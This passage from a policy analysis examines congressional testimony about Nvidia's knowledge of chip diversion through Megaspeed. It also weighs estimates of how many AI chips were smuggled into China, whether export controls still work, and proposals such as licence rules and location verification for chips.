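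Huang did not concede that Nvidia had knowingly supplied smugglers. In his written testimony, he said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them or would do so. Because the claim is about what Nvidia believed, it could be true even if many of those customers' chips reached China, or if Nvidia strongly suspected diversion without believing it.

Under the Commerce Department's export regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, and officials can infer it from a person's wilful avoidance of the facts. *Nvidia lawyer 'absolutely' contradicted Jensen Huang* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Huang of "willful blindness". If investigators could prove that Nvidia had avoided learning where restricted chips were going, its lack of certainty would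 be a poor defence. No court has considered Mast's accusation.

Huang wrote that he "did not believe" Megaspeed was diverting chips, but that recent media reports had raised further questions, which Nvidia would continue to investigate. He told senators that Nvidia, like them, was learning about Megaspeed's possible "affiliates" from the press. This is odd, because the US government had asked Nvidia for records of *indirect* sales to Megaspeed 18 months earlier.

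### The general counsel's account

Teter gave the House committees nine hours of testimony on December 2, and Mast said afterwards that it "absolutely" contradicted Huang's. The clearest conflict is over when Huang learned of the "no sell" listing. Huang had testified that it was "quite a bit later." Teter said he told Huang "right away", adding, "I told him that we should do it, and he accepted it." Both quotations from Teter appear in Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away'* (2026), which reported on the release of Teter's transcript on December 7.

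Both men were under oath, and they cannot both be right, though one of them may be misremembering. If Teter is right, Huang personally approved the decision to cut off Megaspeed in June 2025. He would then have known of his company's doubts during the following year and a half, and given Congress a wrong account of when he knew. Teter's account would not make Huang's Taipei remarks any worse, since he made them the month before that decision.

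### Whether the earlier denials were lies

*6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* (Bell, 2026) quotes Huang's answer to the charge of dishonesty: "I made statements that were truthful." Taken literally, this is hard to defend given the evidence already public in May 2025. The most charitable reading is that he meant that he believed his statements when he made them.

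Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, rejects that reading. In her opening remarks, which Hendrix transcribed, she said Huang had "repeatedly lied to the American people, lied to his investors", and perhaps to regulators too. After the hearing, she said he had "demonstrably lied to Congress" and that she would ask her colleagues about referring him to the Justice Department for perjury, according to Inquisitr's *Warren to begin seeking criminal referral of Jensen Huang for alleged perjury* (2026).

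Perjury requires a sworn statement that the speaker knows to be false. Huang's remarks to Bloomberg in Taipei cannot be perjury because he was not under oath, but his answers about Megaspeed in December could be. A referral would only ask the Justice Department to consider a prosecution, and prosecutors would have to prove what Huang knew. Teter's testimony might help them on the date of the listing. Most other points would be harder to prove because Huang so often said that he could not recall.

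The administration has taken Huang's side. Warren told the hearing that, according to Trump, the government "does not have evidence that anyone is engaged in any unlawful conduct." Trump had also said that a thorough investigation cleared Huang before his reinstatement. But Huang told the House that nobody from the administration had contacted him or Nvidia's staff, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats. He presumably meant about that investigation, since Commerce had asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed records in 2025. An investigation that did not question Huang or his staff could easily find no evidence against him. Trump's assurance has the same weakness as Huang's assurance in Taipei, and it is in tension with the criminal investigation of Megaspeed that the Justice Department confirmed in November.

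Meeks also reported that Huang testified the administration had asked Nvidia to donate to the White House ballroom. Nvidia gave the money shortly before the administration allowed sales of the H200 to China. The timing alone does not prove that the donation bought the approval, but it gives Congress a reason not to rely solely on the president's word.

### New compliance posts

Nvidia has responded with changes to its management. Huang told the Senate that the company had created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and that the board had set up a National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee. The chief security officer will report directly to him. Nvidia has also developed software to help detect smuggled chips.

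The intelligence post could address a gap if its holder investigates who is behind a buyer and where servers go after the first sale. The Megaspeed testimony showed that Huang and his top lawyer disagree about who knew what. The board committee could help with this problem, because directors who receive compliance reports themselves do not have to depend on Huang's memory. Huang did not say whether the new chief compliance officer would report to that committee or to him.

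## How many chips were smuggled, and what that means for governing AI through chips

Researchers have used court papers, press reports and customs statistics to estimate how many Nvidia chips have been smuggled into China, since nobody has counted them. Their central estimates range from about 140,000 chips in a single year to more than a million in total, and each is very uncertain.

### Estimates from reported cases

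The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published an early estimate in June 2025. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that about 140,000 AI chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. They ran many simulations, under different assumptions, of two smuggling routes: shell companies buying small lots from resellers, and cloud companies set up as fronts buying large lots directly and sending some of the chips on to China.

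The main weakness of the estimate is that its inputs, such as the number of fronts and the size of their orders, came from a few press reports. Grunewald and Fist also write that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000 chips, which is hard to reconcile with a range that starts at 10,000. As a rough check, they searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s, but sellers can exaggerate.

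Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, projected CNAS's 2024 figure through 2025 and got 452,000 H100-equivalents. This unit expresses the computing power of different chips as a number of H100s. Any error in the CNAS figure carries over into Zakaria's.

In April 2026, Epoch AI published a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through the end of 2025. It averaged two calculations. The first began with a list of alleged diversions worth about 282,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The second multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each sold. Their medians were 530,000 and 700,000. Both calculations use some of the same press reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

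The first calculation depends heavily on what share of smuggling investigators and reporters detect. If they detect 80%, the true total is 1.25 times what they have found, and if they detect 10%, it is ten times as much. Epoch AI used a median of 25%, influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but nobody knows whether chip smuggling is detected at similar rates.

Two cases make up almost 90% of the list. One, involving Supermicro, accounts for about 141,000 H100-equivalents. The indictment describes most of the buyer's $2.5 billion of servers as diverted, so Epoch AI assumed that at least half reached China rather than using the prosecutors' figure of $510 million.

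The other is Megaspeed, at about 111,000. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request and could not find about 50,000 of its 136,000 chips. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, reports that Nvidia later visited more warehouses and said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips. If so, most of the Megaspeed entry disappears, a possibility Epoch AI's model allows for. But two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers, so Nvidia needs to explain the recount further.

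### The Malaysian trade gap

Customs statistics can reveal shipments that no investigator noticed. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, another Epoch AI analysis, by Juniewicz, compares Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling could produce this gap. Restricted chips are legal to sell inside China, so an importer has little reason to hide them from Chinese customs, but the exporter has good reason to hide where they are going.

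There are innocent explanations too. The customs category includes ordinary servers as well as AI servers. And as Nanos, Patel and Sherman explain in *No Red Flags* (2026), China records imports by the country that made them, while Taiwan, for example, records exports by the country they are shipped to. If Malaysia records exports as Taiwan does, a server built in Malaysia and sent through Hong Kong would appear in China's figures as Malaysian but not in Malaysia's exports to China. China's method can also conceal smuggling, because a Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia counts as Taiwanese when it reaches China.

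Suppose, though, that the whole $3.2 billion gap consists of servers with eight AI chips each. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* reports that Malaysian customs seized 30 servers worth $12 million, or $400,000 each. A lower price is $268,000, the average value of the shipments that C4ADS (2026) traced through Asia.

$3.2 billion ÷ $400,000 = 8,000 servers, or 64,000 chips

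$3.2 billion ÷ $268,000 ≈ 11,940 servers, or about 95,500 chips

The smaller number of chips could represent more computing power. A $400,000 server is more likely to contain B200s, each with about 2.3 times the computing power of an H100 by the measure the export rules use, so 64,000 B200s would equal about 145,000 H100s. If ordinary servers or bookkeeping accounted for half the gap, all these figures would halve.

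### The estimates of November and December 2026

In November 2026 Grunewald estimated that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together "probably make up almost half of China's AI compute." ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the country's total supply, including rented chips, at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range from 1.8 million to 4.8 million. If that total and Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips are both right, smuggled chips make up just under a quarter of the supply, and rented chips would have to make up roughly another quarter to reach Grunewald's figure.

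Grunewald also cites a report by The Information that Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed chief executive, helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. That is more chips than in Epoch AI's entire list, but the claim comes from two people who know her. It is also unclear how many of these chips are among those Megaspeed bought.

The largest estimate comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, where Nanos, Patel and Sherman wrote on December 4 that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power had ended up in China. Grunewald estimates that the $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers need over 100 megawatts, and Epoch AI counts about 80,000 chips in them, or about 1.25 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 1.5 gigawatts would run roughly 1.2 million chips.

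SemiAnalysis gives no range for its figure, which rests partly on private data that it sells to subscribers. Its public evidence is mostly trade statistics, which Nanos and colleagues call "infallible" even though they explain that import and export records never match. Their evidence from prices is better, because servers reaching China from Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary machines.

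| Estimate | Period | Original figure | Rough H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 103,000 |
| Zakaria | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 660,000 |
| Juniewicz | 2024–25, Malaysia only | $3.2 billion gap | 95,000 to 145,000 |
| Nanos and colleagues | Apparently to late 2026 | Over 1.5 gigawatts | About 2 million |

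The last conversion assumes the same mix of chips as in the Supermicro case. The result is above the top of Epoch AI's range, but it seems to cover most of an extra year.

### Small for Nvidia, large for China

Adding up the criminal cases gives a much lower total. In an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) said that the ten or more known schemes set a minimum for the volume of smuggling. Prosecutors charge only what they think they can prove, often long after the event. In the Supermicro case, US officials had put a hold on shipments to the buyer well before the indictment became public. The total is a minimum only if the allegations are correct and the chips arrived, which is why Epoch AI says its own list is neither a minimum nor a maximum.

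Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up about 3% of the world's AI computing power, but about a third of China's. Nvidia could lose track of that many chips without noticing anything odd in its revenue, while Chinese developers might be unable to train a large model without them.

Legal sales have brought China less computing power than smuggling. According to Epoch AI, the country imported almost $18 billion of H20s between their launch in 2024 and the licence requirement of April 2025. But the H20 is a weak chip, so these provided only as much computing power as about 220,000 H100s. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since the US government allowed their sale in December 2025. That is a seventh of Epoch AI's lowest estimate for smuggling.

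A House committee's figure for licensed sales, 879,000 chips, is far higher. It is probably the number that licences allowed. It can hardly be the number of H200s delivered, because Nvidia's $2.4 billion in licensed sales for the quarter would then work out at under $3,000 a chip. If Chinese buyers had received that many H200s, licensed sales would have exceeded Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling.

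### Whether the controls still work

Grunewald and Fist conclude that the United States should enforce its rules better. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 paper by Goujon and Reynolds for the research firm Rhodium Group, estimates the effect of strict controls. With them, the computing power installed in the United States in 2027 would be twelve times the amount available to Chinese firms, instead of six times. But that scenario also restricts remote access and withdraws the H200 licences, so better enforcement against smuggling would account for only part of the gain.

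The results for 2030 depend more on how fast China's chip production grows. If it grows slowly, the United States would have 17 times as much computing power as China under strict controls and five times as much under a more permissive policy. If it grows quickly, those figures fall to five and three, so controls would make less difference.

Huang argues that tighter controls would make that success more likely by pushing China towards self-reliance. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues more narrowly that the grey market is growing faster than the system meant to contain it, and that buyers will get around any single point of control. It still treats export controls as a key tool but calls for other measures alongside them.

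The claim that controls fail is in some tension with the claim that they speed up Chinese chipmaking. If smugglers could supply everything Chinese developers wanted, those developers would be under little pressure to use domestic chips. Relaxing the rules has not obviously slowed China's efforts either. Beijing restricted imports of the H20 after Washington allowed them again in July 2025. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) found that H200 sales would help Chinese developers in the short term but did not appear to be changing China's push for its own chips.

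There is good evidence that export controls still limit China's computing power. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's output. Huawei's flagship chip has about a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's B300, so Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) projects that China will own less than 5% as much computing power as the United States this year, though renting could increase its supply by more than 60%.

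Prices are the best evidence on the other side. Grunewald and Fist found that smuggled chips in 2024 did not cost much more than legal ones in the United States and arrived within weeks. Epoch AI puts the resale price at up to twice the original. Either way, a well-funded developer could afford them. The controls seem to limit the total quantity of chips instead, which matters most for the largest models.

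### Agreements that depend on counting chips

Some people want governments not only to deny chips to a rival but also to limit or monitor the most powerful AI systems by tracking the hardware needed to build them, an approach known as compute governance. An international agreement to do this would need a reliable starting count of chips. Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips is 1.3 million H100-equivalents wide, and its median is about what xAI, a leading American developer, owned at the end of 2025. With that much uncertainty, a country could hide as many chips as a frontier developer owns.

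Inspectors who found 200,000 undeclared chips would not know whether these were most of the undeclared chips in the country or a small fraction. This matters less for an agreement that covers only very large data centres, which need a lot of electricity and are hard to conceal. It matters more for one that limits a country's total number of chips, because small lots spread across many companies would count towards the limit and be hard to find.

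Smuggling also affects whether the United States would slow its AI development. According to Rhodium Group, supporters of strict controls argue that the country can do so only if China slows in parallel. A large hidden supply of chips would make it harder to trust that China was slowing too.

### More inspectors and wider licence rules

BIS had six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia when Grunewald and Fist wrote in 2025, and reportedly had only two in-house Mandarin speakers in May 2024. Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers' profits from three reported cases came to $140 million, more than double the bureau's annual enforcement budget. The White House had asked Congress to raise the bureau's total budget from $191 million to $313 million. The increase would pay for more visits to data centres, but the smugglers in the Supermicro case allegedly deceived inspectors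 with fake equipment, and US officials have little freedom to investigate inside China.

In November 2026 the US government widened the licence rules. A press release from BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the new rule, although BIS normally writes its own. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents. They also need one for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the user is a qualifying company with an American headquarters or parent. On November 23 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to its trade blacklist.

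The prospect of tighter controls immediately affected lawful business too. Teoh (2026) reported in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that banks had halted about half of all financing deals for planned data centres in Malaysia. Nanos and colleagues describe server makers telling customers in the region that they could not ship existing orders.

The rule gives officials a chance to examine a buyer before the chips leave, but they can still approve a false application. It also does little about schemes that begin with a sale inside the United States, like the one in Texas, where smugglers never intended to apply for a licence. If Nanos and colleagues are right that re-exports from the United States are the largest source of smuggled chips, the new country requirements miss the biggest part of the problem.

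### Checking where a chip is

Location verification would test whether a chip is still where its owner says it is. In the most promising version, a trusted server sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance:

maximum distance = speed of light × reply time ÷ 2

= 300,000 km per second × 0.01 seconds ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

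The delay is halved because the signal travels to the chip and back. If a server in Singapore receives a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away. The nearest Chinese province, the island of Hainan, is more than 1,900 km from Singapore, so the chip cannot be in mainland China. The true limit is nearer 1,000 km, because signals travel through optical fibre at about two-thirds of the speed of light.

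Timing a chip's reply to a server limits how far away the chip can be, because a smuggler can delay the reply but can't make it travel faster than light. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* therefore finds this method harder to fool than GPS, though less precise. The chip must sign its reply with a secret key so that a computer in Singapore can't answer for a chip smuggled to China, but someone who extracted the key could still fake the chip's location.

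A slow reply is weak evidence that a chip has been moved, because network congestion can also delay replies from chips that are where they should be. The method also works badly near the border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a server there would need a reply within about a millisecond to rule out that the chip had crossed the border, and the equipment may take longer than that to respond. If a chip never replies, investigators have a reason to look into it, but they can't tell from the silence where it is.

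Feldgoise and his CSET colleagues compared ways of locating chips, including signal timing, inventory software, and physical, mail-in and video inspections. They judged only signal timing and physical inspections to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing did. Inspectors would still be useful for following up on a missing or suspicious reply.

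Critics point out that a chip's location does not reveal who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. This is a good reason not to rely on location checks to police remote access, but a weak objection to using them against smuggling, because smuggling investigators need to know where the chips are. The article also argues that real-time tracking is unworkable at scale, but occasional checks do not require it.

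### Kill switches and backdoors

Nvidia has objected to building controls into its chips. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that hackers and hostile states could exploit a kill switch, which would let someone disable a chip remotely, or a backdoor, which would give someone hidden access to it. He said such features would also damage trust in American technology. Nvidia had commercial reasons to worry about this, since China's internet regulator had just summoned the company over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip.

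These are strong arguments against a kill switch, but a location check doesn't have to disable anything. It can be a signed reply to a timed message that can't change the chip's settings or read its owner's data. Any extra software carries some security risk, and customers may fear that a government will later demand more than a location. Publishing the code would let outsiders check what the software does.

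Nvidia's own Fleet Intelligence software monitors the condition of a customer's GPUs and can help establish where they are, which weakens the case that reporting a chip's location is inherently dangerous. But customers choose whether to install it, and a smuggler has no reason to.

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would make such checks compulsory. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says the original version would require advanced chips to have security mechanisms before export, which could include periodic location checks, and would require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion. Tavenner still described the act as a proposal on October 30, 2026. If it does not become law before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
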